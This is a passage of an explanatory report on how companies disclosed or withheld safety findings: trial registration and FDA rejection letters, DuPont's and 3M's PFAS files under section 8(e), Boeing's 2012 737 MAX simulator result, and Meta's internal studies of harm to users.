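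But other things also changed around 2000. Heart patients were getting better routine care, which left new drugs less room to improve on it, and researchers may have already tested the most promising ideas. Null results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of the largest and found that only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main measure. Kaplan and Irvin's before-and-after comparison of 55 trials fits the view that registration made reporting more honest, but it can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes in those years.

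It is also hard to tell how much the policy changes improved the reporting of antidepressant trials. Turner and colleagues think the changes probably played a major role, but they concede that lawsuits and publicity, including their own 2008 paper, might have brought about much of the improvement anyway.

### Compliance and fines

Many sponsors have ignored the law. In the *Lancet* in 2020, DeVito and colleagues reported checking every trial in the registry that was due to report under it. Fewer than half had posted results within the year allowed, and many had posted nothing. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because a large drug company has a department to deal with regulators, while a university may leave the task to a professor who has moved on to another project. This suggests that many of the results still missing are missing because of neglect.

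Enforcement was almost nonexistent for more than a decade, and the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021. Turner and colleagues blame a lack of political will and cite a public tracking website on which uncollected fines had passed $5 billion. That sum is the most the government could have charged all the late sponsors, so it reflects the number of late trials more than what anyone owes. Many journals that promised to refuse unregistered trials have also kept publishing them.

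The duty to report trial results does some good even though nobody enforces it, because anyone can use the registry to find and name late sponsors without waiting for the FDA. But so many trials are overdue through neglect that a reader can't tell from a missed deadline whether a company is hiding something.

### The FDA's rejection letters

Registering a trial does not give outsiders access to the FDA's judgement of it. When the agency declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For decades it kept these letters confidential, so investors, doctors and patients had to rely on whatever the company chose to announce.

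Lurie and colleagues, who had access to the letters because they worked at the FDA, compared them with the companies' press releases in a 2015 article in the *BMJ*. Some companies had announced nothing, and the press releases that did appear left out most of the agency's objections. Several letters reported that more patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. Companies were more forthcoming when the FDA asked for a new trial, perhaps because investors would soon notice the delay.

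Some omissions are defensible. A letter can list dozens of technical points, many about manufacturing, and a press release has to be shorter. Companies also argue that a letter can reveal trade secrets to competitors. Neither reason justifies leaving out deaths, which a company can report in one sentence without revealing how it makes the drug.

In 2025 the FDA began to publish its rejection letters, with confidential passages removed. It started with letters about products it later approved, which were the least awkward for the companies, and then added some about products it had not approved. It also promised to release new letters soon after sending them. A company that misdescribes a rejection now has to expect that readers can check its account against the letter. No comparison like that of Lurie and colleagues has yet shown whether press releases have become more candid.

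The letters also help fill the gap Turner's method left for drugs the agency rejected. But researchers will still see nothing if a company gives up before applying for approval, as SmithKline Beecham did with adolescent depression.

### What registration leaves open

Registration makes it much harder to hide a whole trial. In Turner and colleagues' list of newer antidepressant trials, all 22 trials with a registry number were published, while six of the eight without one were not. This may partly reflect age, because the trials without numbers could have ended before companies began to register trials routinely.

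Rewriting is easier to get away with. The two desvenlafaxine trials that were reported together as a success both had registry numbers. Anyone who looked them up would learn that the trials were separate, but most doctors read an article, or only its summary, and don't check the registry. Outsiders can use the registry to detect a change of main measure if the original entry is precise. An entry that lists only "improvement in depression" leaves the sponsor free to choose among scales, time points and ways of handling dropouts after seeing the data.

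Harms are harder to check than benefits. The 2007 law requires a summary, and the sponsor's staff decide which heading each event goes under. If a company posted a table with six cases of "emotional lability" today, it could meet its deadline without telling readers that some of the patients had tried to kill themselves. Researchers uncovered this in Study 329 by using the forms that doctors had filled in for individual patients, which the law doesn't require sponsors to publish. Turner's studies didn't cover safety, so the improvement they found in reporting may not extend to harms.

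A sponsor can also still stop a trial early. Registration puts the stop on record, so a trial in people could not vanish unnoticed the way Pover's rat project could, but "business reasons" is an acceptable explanation. The duty to report results might also discourage companies from running some trials. They have to run trials to get a new drug approved, so the law probably deters few of those. But once a drug is on the market for adults, doctors can prescribe it to children without any trial in children. A company that expected a result like those of Studies 377 and 701, and knew it would have to post the result, might prefer to keep selling the drug without running a trial in children.

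Turner and colleagues favour Registered Reports, a model in which researchers submit their question and methods before running the study, and the journal decides then whether to publish it. Because nobody knows the result yet, neither the editor nor the author can base a decision on it, and switching measures later would break the agreement. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, though few major medical journals were among them. The model works only for authors who want to publish, since a journal can't make a sponsor submit its plans. A company that fears the result can still take the study elsewhere or not start it.

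## The duty to report chemical dangers and the case of PFAS

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without testing it and showing the FDA the results. For industrial chemicals, American law relies much more on companies to report the dangers they come across. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it knows the agency already has the information.

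### What companies must report

The EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* interprets "immediately" as within 30 days for most findings. Small companies are not exempt. Employees are personally responsible for reporting what they learn, unless their employer has a proper internal procedure and they have told the designated supervisor. If the company then decides not to report, it is supposed to tell the employee, who may report directly to the EPA.

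Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur, not on the chemical's economic benefits. The EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of answers to common questions, explains how to weigh seriousness and likelihood. For cancer, birth defects and other very serious effects, a company should assume that people are exposed if the chemical is on the market. For lesser effects, it has to consider the amount of exposure. Preliminary results count, and a company should not hold back an animal study because it doubts that the finding applies to people.

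A laboratory that tests a chemical for its manufacturer has no duty to report what it finds, because the duty belongs to the manufacturer. The manufacturer does not have to look for dangers, so it can skip a test. However, the EPA says that deliberately avoiding information does not excuse a failure to report it.

### DuPont's files on C8

PFAS are a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals that repel oil and water and barely break down in nature or in the body. 3M made two of the best known, PFOS and PFOA. From 1951 it sold PFOA to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon and called it C8.

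*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares what the two companies knew with what scientists had published. It draws on 39 internal documents, dated 1961 to 2006, that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained by suing DuPont. Because the collection is small and came from a plaintiff's lawyer, it is good evidence of what the companies knew by certain dates, but not of everything they did with that knowledge.

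In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses. By 1970 the company's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In a 1979 report, the laboratory described two dogs that died two days after swallowing a single dose.

Gaber and colleagues say in their summary that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community did, but elsewhere they give a gap of at least 21 years. Forty years is roughly the time from the 1970 finding to 2011, when a scientific panel set up under a legal settlement linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other human diseases. But the 1970 finding was not about cancer in people, and other researchers were publishing evidence of liver damage in animals during the 1980s, so the shorter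 figure fits the record better for liver damage.

In 1980 the two companies began asking workers about their pregnancies. DuPont's results covered eight pregnancies. One baby had eye defects and a single nostril, another had defects of the eye and tear duct, and a third had C8 in its umbilical cord blood. If 3 per cent of babies have a serious defect anyway, two or more in eight would occur by chance about one time in 45. Eight pregnancies are too few to show that C8 caused the defects. But both affected babies had eye defects, and researchers had reported eye changes in the fetuses of rats exposed to C8, so there was good reason to study more births.

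DuPont moved women away from jobs that exposed them to C8 and presented this as a precaution. In prepared answers for employees, dated April 1981, it said it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". The company may not have had all its results by then, since the EPA dates the cord blood finding to June. But according to Gaber and colleagues, it never told employees about the defects. A pregnant worker would have wanted to know about them, whether or not anyone could prove the cause.

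Nakayama (2005), the EPA's head of enforcement, sets out the agency's case against DuPont in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*. The company also tested its neighbours' water, and in 1987 it learned that tap water near its West Virginia plant contained more C8 than its own guideline of one part per billion. It confirmed this in 1988 and 1991 but did not report the results to the EPA under section 8(e). In 1997 the agency, which was overseeing a clean-up at the plant, asked for all "known toxicological information" on the chemical. DuPont's reply left out the cord blood finding. The EPA learned of that finding only in March 2001, when Bilott sent in the documents, nearly twenty years after DuPont got the result.

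### 3M and the public's blood

3M told the EPA about fluorinated chemicals in its workers' blood long before it told the agency that other people had them too. In 1980 its medical director even published a paper saying that the chemicals had not made the workers ill. But ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist* (2024) recounts that a few of the company's scientists and lawyers had learned in the 1970s that PFOS was in the blood of people around the country. Finding a chemical in people who have never been near the factory is more surprising than finding it in the workers who make it, and suggests that almost anyone could be exposed.

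In 1979 an internal 3M report called PFOS "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended longer studies. That year 3M executives consulted Harold Hodge, a respected toxicologist, but according to ProPublica they told him only part of what they knew. They told him that laboratory animals had sickened and died and that factory workers had liver abnormalities, but apparently not that PFOS had been found in the general public's blood.

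In 1997, 3M chemist Kris Hansen's boss asked her to check whether a laboratory had made a mistake. The laboratory had tested Red Cross blood for comparison, expecting it to be free of fluorinated chemicals, but kept finding a contaminant. Hansen tested samples from dozens of blood banks and found PFOS in every one. By her account, her superiors halted the work and persuaded her that the chemicals in people's blood were safe. She had spent her time rediscovering the contamination because 3M had shared its earlier finding with so few people.

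The EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order*, which settled the agency's case against 3M, says that the company began telling the agency in May 1998 about measurements of the chemicals in the public's blood. This was within a year and a half of Hansen's first test, but some two decades after the original discovery. 3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making some of the chemicals.

### Falling below the threshold

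A company that wants to keep a result from the EPA can argue that section 8(e) doesn't cover it. The EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) calls for companies to report even a single birth defect if a chemical is "strongly implicated". DuPont could have argued that eight pregnancies did not strongly implicate C8. When the EPA later brought its case, the charge concerned C8 passing from mother to fetus, which the cord blood showed directly, rather than the defects.

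DuPont was ready to argue that the cord blood finding was "merely confirmatory", because it had already sent the EPA similar results from animals. The law excuses a company from reporting what the EPA already knows. But the EPA had no human data on whether the chemical crossed the placenta, and people may differ from rats in this respect.

The rule on contamination is more open to interpretation. Under the 2003 guidance, a company must report a chemical in water or soil only if it knows that the chemical causes serious harm, and if people or wildlife are exposed or likely to be. A company that considers its chemical harmless can therefore conclude that it need not report contamination, and outsiders who don't know about the contamination have no reason to test the chemical. DuPont used this reasoning in 1991, when it decided not to notify the EPA about C8 around the plant because "no health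 hazards exist based on the information we have".

Whether a test result counts as abnormal can depend on where the company sets the threshold. In 1978 DuPont's doctor found that elevated liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, were nearly four times as common in workers near Teflon production as in workers elsewhere. The company had two laboratories analyse the samples. Their enzyme results rose and fell together, but the laboratories used different ranges for "normal". DuPont chose the wider range, which put most of the worrying results within normal limits, and found no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

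A reporting threshold is reasonable, as it is in the laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. An agency that received every routine test could easily miss the important ones. In 2000 the EPA asked 3M for everything it had on fluorinated chemicals, and the company sent about 1,300 studies, 34 of which it later classed as section 8(e) reports. But a threshold leaves the company to decide which results to send, and the agency can seldom check that decision without seeing the results the company left out.

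### An amnesty and two settlements

In 1991 the EPA offered an amnesty to companies that searched their files for unreported results and handed them over. Each company would pay fixed penalties up to a ceiling, and could then hand over further reports without paying more. Several paid $1 million, the most the agency had collected under section 8(e) until the DuPont case.

DuPont joined the amnesty and settled in 1996, but did not report the cord blood finding. The company argued in its defence that, under the amnesty, the EPA had waived its right to penalise unreported contamination. The judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of the relevant documents. In the settlement, the EPA agreed to count penalties for the drinking water only from 1992 to 1996, which came to about $1 million.

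The maximum penalty for withholding the cord blood finding alone was $183.8 million, because the law allowed up to $27,500 for each day of delay. But Nakayama explains why the EPA doubted it could collect this much. If a judge had accepted that the finding would not have changed the agency's work, the EPA would have divided the sum by thirty under its own policy, leaving $6.1 million. If the judge had instead allowed penalties only for the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been $16.6 million. If DuPont had won both arguments, it would have faced about $550,000. It could also have argued that the charge came too late altogether.

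DuPont settled in December 2005, without admitting liability, for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million for environmental projects. It was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. But Gaber and colleagues point out that the two sums together were less than 2 per cent of DuPont's annual revenue from products involving PFOA, which was roughly $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* put the company's Teflon profits at about $200 million a year, so the penalty alone equalled less than three weeks of profit.

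3M paid far less in 2006, settling 244 counts, not all of them about PFAS, for $1,521,983. That was less than an hour's sales for a company then selling more than $20 billion of goods a year. 3M had agreed to audit its own files and pay $15,000 for each late report involving human data and $6,000 for any other. It admitted no violation in connection with the 234 late studies, and the EPA did not independently check whether the law had required 3M to report them.

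Low penalties can be worthwhile if they bring in studies that the EPA would otherwise never see. But if a company expects to pay only $6,000 for reporting a study years late, it has little financial reason to report on time. Lawsuits cost DuPont more than sixty times as much as the EPA's penalty, with personal injury claims over C8 reaching $670.7 million by 2023. Still, the EPA says reports from industry increased significantly after it filed its first complaint against DuPont in 2004, so even a modest chance of a penalty may have had some effect.

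### Reports the EPA did not publish

A report can reach the regulator and still do little good. Between 2006 and 2013 DuPont sent the EPA 16 reports on GenX, its replacement for PFOA. In animal tests, GenX caused many of the same problems as PFOA, including cancer. According to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021), the reports were in the agency's public database, ChemView, but the EPA seemed unaware of them. Meanwhile, GenX got into the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. In October 2021 the agency used mainly those reports to assess GenX and found it very toxic.

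Companies had also made some reports useless to the public by claiming the chemical's name as confidential business information and removing it. The EPA announced in 2010 that it would review such claims and publish the names if the claims were not legitimate.

The EPA posted 569 section 8(e) reports in 2018, then almost entirely stopped posting them at the start of 2019, although companies kept sending them. Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that the reports were also missing from the databases that the agency's own risk assessors used most, and that staff did not evaluate them. The EPA disputed this, saying that staff reviewed every report, but conceded that the internal database holding them could be cumbersome.

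The agency blamed a lack of money and staff. It told Bloomberg Law that the employee who updated the database had retired and that the law didn't require it to post the reports (*EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data*, 2021). It had also moved some of the people who entered reports to work on an online tool that let companies follow their applications for new chemicals. Some critics suspected that the industry had lobbied for the stoppage, but they offered no direct evidence. The only way to see a new report immediately was to visit the agency's headquarters in Washington.

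In January 2022 PEER, a group that represents whistleblowers in government agencies, sued for the records. The EPA resumed posting on 3 February. In November the EPA (2022) announced that it had published more than 3,300 reports from the three missing years and would try to post new ones within a week of receiving them.

In 2026 companies still have to report under section 8(e), and the EPA's promise to post reports promptly was still on its website in February. It is not clear how well the agency is keeping that promise.

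## The Boeing 737 MAX test result kept from the regulator

No rule required Boeing to give the result of a 2012 simulator test of its 737 MAX airliner to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe. DuPont, by contrast, had to argue that its duty to report did not cover the cord blood finding. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes.

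The main source on the test is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after they collected about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. The report harshly criticizes Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes internal documents in enough detail for readers to check many of its conclusions.

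### MCAS and the four-second assumption

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS measured this angle with only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots disabled it.

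If a fault moved the stabiliser, pilots could stop it by cutting the stabiliser's electric power. Boeing assumed they would act quickly, because the fault would look like a runaway stabiliser, a well-known emergency. FAA guidance assumes pilots will recognise a runaway and deal with it within four seconds. An international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification could find no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

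A failed sensor also sets off several other warnings that seem unrelated to the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of them at once. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before the Indonesian crash, and it landed safely only because a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew what to do. The captain logged some of the warnings but not the runaway stabiliser or the switches that had stopped it, so the next crew did not know about either.

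### The test in 2012

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer e-mailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a steadily tightening turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, had reacted in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten seconds to react and found the condition "catastrophic". The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

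The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as "hazardous", assuming that pilots who knew about the system would react quickly enough, or raise it to "catastrophic", assuming that some would not. Boeing chose "hazardous". FAA guidance says that the failure of a single component should never cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have made it hard to justify relying on one sensor.

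Two pilots are far too few to show how common slow reactions are. If one of two is slow, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of slow pilots runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. The sensible response would have been to test more pilots, preferably ordinary airline crews who did not know what was coming.

The test also did not reproduce the crashes. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser further at low speed, but did not repeat its failure analyses. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The 2012 result therefore gave reason to doubt the assumption behind the design, but it did not predict what would happen.

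### Six records of one result

Between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing included the result in at least six versions of an internal coordination sheet that set out the requirements for MCAS. In nearly the same wording, each version gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and described a reaction slower than ten seconds as catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing rated the failure as hazardous in the sheets, provided that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked as a team.

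One version is dated 30 March 2016. That day, a few hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that the system "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved his request learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee was unable to interview Forkner, and could not establish whether he knew about the redesign when he wrote or whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

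In 2012 the engineer had asked about pilots who knew about MCAS, but most MAX pilots now had no way of knowing that it existed. Boeing could say that pilots already trained for runaway stabilisers and did not need to know which system had caused one, but that did not answer the engineer's question.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing about the ten-second reaction. He told the committee's staff that he had learned of it only while preparing for his 2020 interview with them. He also had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He was responsible for the design, but the engineers reported to the heads of their own specialities rather than to him. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, had not known about the ten-second reaction either.

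At Saranac and at Philip Morris, the people who decided what to release knew what they were holding back. At Boeing, at least four employees with responsibilities to the FAA had seen the written result, but it did not come up at the meeting where managers approved the system, and the FAA did not consider it when certifying the aircraft.

The committee made the result public at a hearing on 30 October 2019, almost seven years after the e-mail and more than seven months after the second crash. Newspapers and broadcasters covered it widely. Five weeks later, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he was unaware of it.

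### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The four employees who had seen the result were "authorized representatives". Under an arrangement called delegated certification, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its rules. The company pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's own engineers know a design better than any official could. AI developers can make the same argument for judging their own models.

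All four had prepared, reviewed, approved or received the coordination sheets. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the ten-second reaction. They may not have broken any rule by staying silent, and they may have seen one line in a technical document that already rated the failure and seemed to settle the matter.

In another case, an engineer serving as a representative recognised a danger but did not report it to the FAA, which alone could have overruled Boeing. In December 2015 the engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, the engineer asked about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down if the readings were faulty. A meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed.

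In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People under pressure may be more likely to answer such a survey, so these figures could be too high for representatives as a whole. But even much lower figures would be a problem, because the arrangement depends on employees being willing to report bad news about their employer.

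The FAA did not make up for what the representatives left out. According to the committee, the agency asked too few questions and its offices communicated poorly with one another. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

### The warning that did not work

Boeing's handling of a faulty cockpit alert is harder to explain as an oversight. The "AOA Disagree" alert was supposed to tell pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, as they would if one had failed. The alert was standard on the MAX, but the software made it work only with an optional display that most airlines did not buy. As a result, more than 80 per cent of the aircraft had no working alert.

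Boeing blamed its software supplier, although it had tested the software itself in July 2015 and missed the problem. It discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. It decided to postpone the fix until 2020, when a new version of the aircraft was due, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and the supplier wrongly believed the airlines knew.

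In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air, the Indonesian airline, a manual that described the alert as if it worked. A Lion Air aircraft crashed that October after one of its sensors failed. Boeing told the FAA and its customers about the alert only after the crash, more than 14 months after finding the fault.

Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, and the FAA agreed that its rules did not require one. But once the alert was part of the approved design, every aircraft needed a working one. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down, but it might have helped the pilots work out what was wrong. Boeing's reason for staying silent is not on record, but the company knew about the fault, had a notice ready and kept delivering aircraft.

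### Fragmented knowledge or intent

Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had found no record of sharing the coordination sheets with the FAA, and that it had not been required to share them. The committee accepts that sharing was not required but calls the silence "inexcusable". Boeing also said its experts had discussed repeated activation and decided that crews could handle it with well-understood techniques. Teal defended the company by saying that it had followed the certification process and that the process had shown the aircraft to be safe. According to CBS News, Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about reaction times were wrong.

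The most charitable explanation is that nobody at Boeing knew all the relevant facts. An expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation found that communication had sometimes been fragmented and that nobody had been required to assess the risk of the aircraft as a whole. The handling of the 2012 result fits this explanation well. Someone trying to hide the finding would probably not have copied it into six versions of a technical document. Teal and Leverkuhn said they had never heard of it, and if that is true, they could not have ordered anyone to conceal it. We have only their word for this, but the committee published nothing that contradicts it.

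Minutes from June 2013 record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. Because they planned this description, fragmentation does not explain how Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA.

Boeing had a strong financial motive for this. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Forkner later wrote to a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of such training.

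These documents show Boeing employees trying to keep MCAS from attracting attention, but none shows anyone deciding to hide the ten-second reaction. The two explanations are compatible. Once Boeing had made avoiding simulator training a design goal, an engineer who raised doubts about pilots' reactions with senior managers or the FAA would have been working against the programme. If nobody was responsible for reporting such a result to the FAA, Boeing could withhold it without anyone ordering that. There may therefore be no individual who concealed the result, even though the FAA was as badly informed as if someone had.

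The FAA might not have acted on the result. In December 2018, after the first crash, it estimated that without a correction to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, and it still let the MAX fly. The result would probably have been more useful in 2016, when the FAA was deciding how much training pilots needed. It settled on a computer course of about two hours. A catastrophic outcome for one of Boeing's own test pilots would have been a good reason to train ordinary pilots in a simulator before they flew the MAX.

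### The criminal case and the 2020 law

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. The charge concerned what its technical pilots had told the FAA about when MCAS could activate, not the 2012 test. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if Boeing paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. They also charged Forkner with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

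In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) recounts that Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of that deal. In May 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit the company.

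Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, give the victims' families $444.5 million, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. In May it refused to rehear the families' appeals, as Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

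The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that if Boeing had been open with the FAA, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. That is plausible but impossible to prove, and no jury will now consider it. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families had supported the deal.

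In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires makers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and about any failure that they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, even when their own employees are certifying the design for the FAA. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as how quickly pilots will react, before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It must also individually approve new employees who certify designs on its behalf, and the act forbids managers to interfere with their work. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

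The act would have required Boeing to report the MCAS failure under either rating, but it might not have required Boeing to mention the pilot's slow response. A company could report a failure as "hazardous" and leave out the test that had made one of its engineers doubt the rating. The FAA would then have to find the test on its own when it checked the four-second assumption.

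## Meta's internal studies of harm to users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employs psychologists and neuroscientists to study how its products affect users. As with Boeing's simulator test, no rule required the company to share the findings with anyone. Outsiders have learned of them mainly through leaks, whistleblowers and lawsuits, and much of the story is still only alleged.

### Project Mercury

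In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, and the survey firm Nielsen tested the effects of deactivating Facebook in a study code-named Project Mercury. According to internal documents quoted in The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety ...".

The finding became public about five years later, in November 2025, because school districts suing Meta and other social media companies had obtained Meta's documents. In their brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the districts asked a federal judge to let the case go to trial. They allege that Meta published nothing, called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One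 employee privately insisted that the conclusions were valid. The districts also allege that Meta lied to Congress about what it knew, according to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025).

According to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*, Meta acknowledges stopping the study but says its method was flawed. If Meta means the flaw its staff discussed at the time, that flaw is real. Researchers can't use a placebo because participants know whether they have left Facebook, and those who have read that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better because they expect to.

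Economists have published experiments with the same weakness. In 2020 Hunt Allcott and three colleagues reported in the *American Economic Review* that people they had paid to leave Facebook for four weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. Allcott and a larger team that included Meta employees ran similar experiments before the 2020 presidential election. They reported in 2025 that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. The difference for Instagram was 0.041.

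These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That gain is less than a third of the 0.31 that Turner and colleagues found for antidepressants in the FDA's data, though the people and the scales were different. A researcher would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, so a much smaller study could easily miss or exaggerate it.

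The published experiments support the direction of Mercury's finding but give no reason to think the effect was large. Participants' expectations might explain part of the effect in every study. That possibility would have justified publishing Mercury with a warning or running a better study. Meta's cooperation with the later experiments counts in its favour, but it also makes it harder for the company to dismiss this kind of research. The first of the economists' papers came out in the same year as Mercury, so the study would have added little to scientific knowledge and is more important as evidence of what Meta knew.

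### The 2021 leak

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to Congress and the press. The best-known documents described surveys in which about a third of the teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Such surveys can't show whether Instagram caused the harm. The company complained that its critics were ignoring more favourable answers, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said people had used the research "to construct a false narrative".

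Former employees say that Meta then tightened its control over research. Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist who worked there from 2018 to 2024, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) says that the company told researchers how to write reports so as to limit its risk, and locked down the internal groups where they had shared data. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), his written answers after the hearing, adds that lawyers reviewed and edited almost every report he issued after the leak.

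Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, gave the subcommittee a similar account. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she recalls the company telling researchers that the censorship was for their own protection, so that they would not be part of any future "leaks". She doubts that she could have issued in 2023 the reports she wrote in the first half of 2022.

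A letter to Zuckerberg from ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) describes similar evidence from the whistleblowers' documents. A "Social Issues Protocol" required extra advance review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. One researcher also reported guidance not to ask teenagers anything that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, which was the subject of the most damaging surveys in the leak.

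Meta had stopped Project Mercury before the leak, so the leak cannot be the whole explanation. By October 2022 the company also faced many lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, which gave its lawyers a separate reason to intervene. The leak probably encouraged some of these lawsuits, so the two influences are hard to separate.

Research on harm also continued. Meta says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replies that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of them, and that the number is irrelevant if lawyers shaped the studies to avoid bad findings. Both accounts could be true. The leak seems to have changed which questions researchers could ask and who saw the answers more than how many studies they ran. It also did some good, since Savage says Instagram made educating parents a priority only afterwards.

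### Research on children in virtual reality

Sattizahn and Savage were two of six current and former researchers who sent a disclosure to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025). They were mainly concerned about Meta's virtual-reality headsets and Horizon Worlds, an app where users meet as animated figures.

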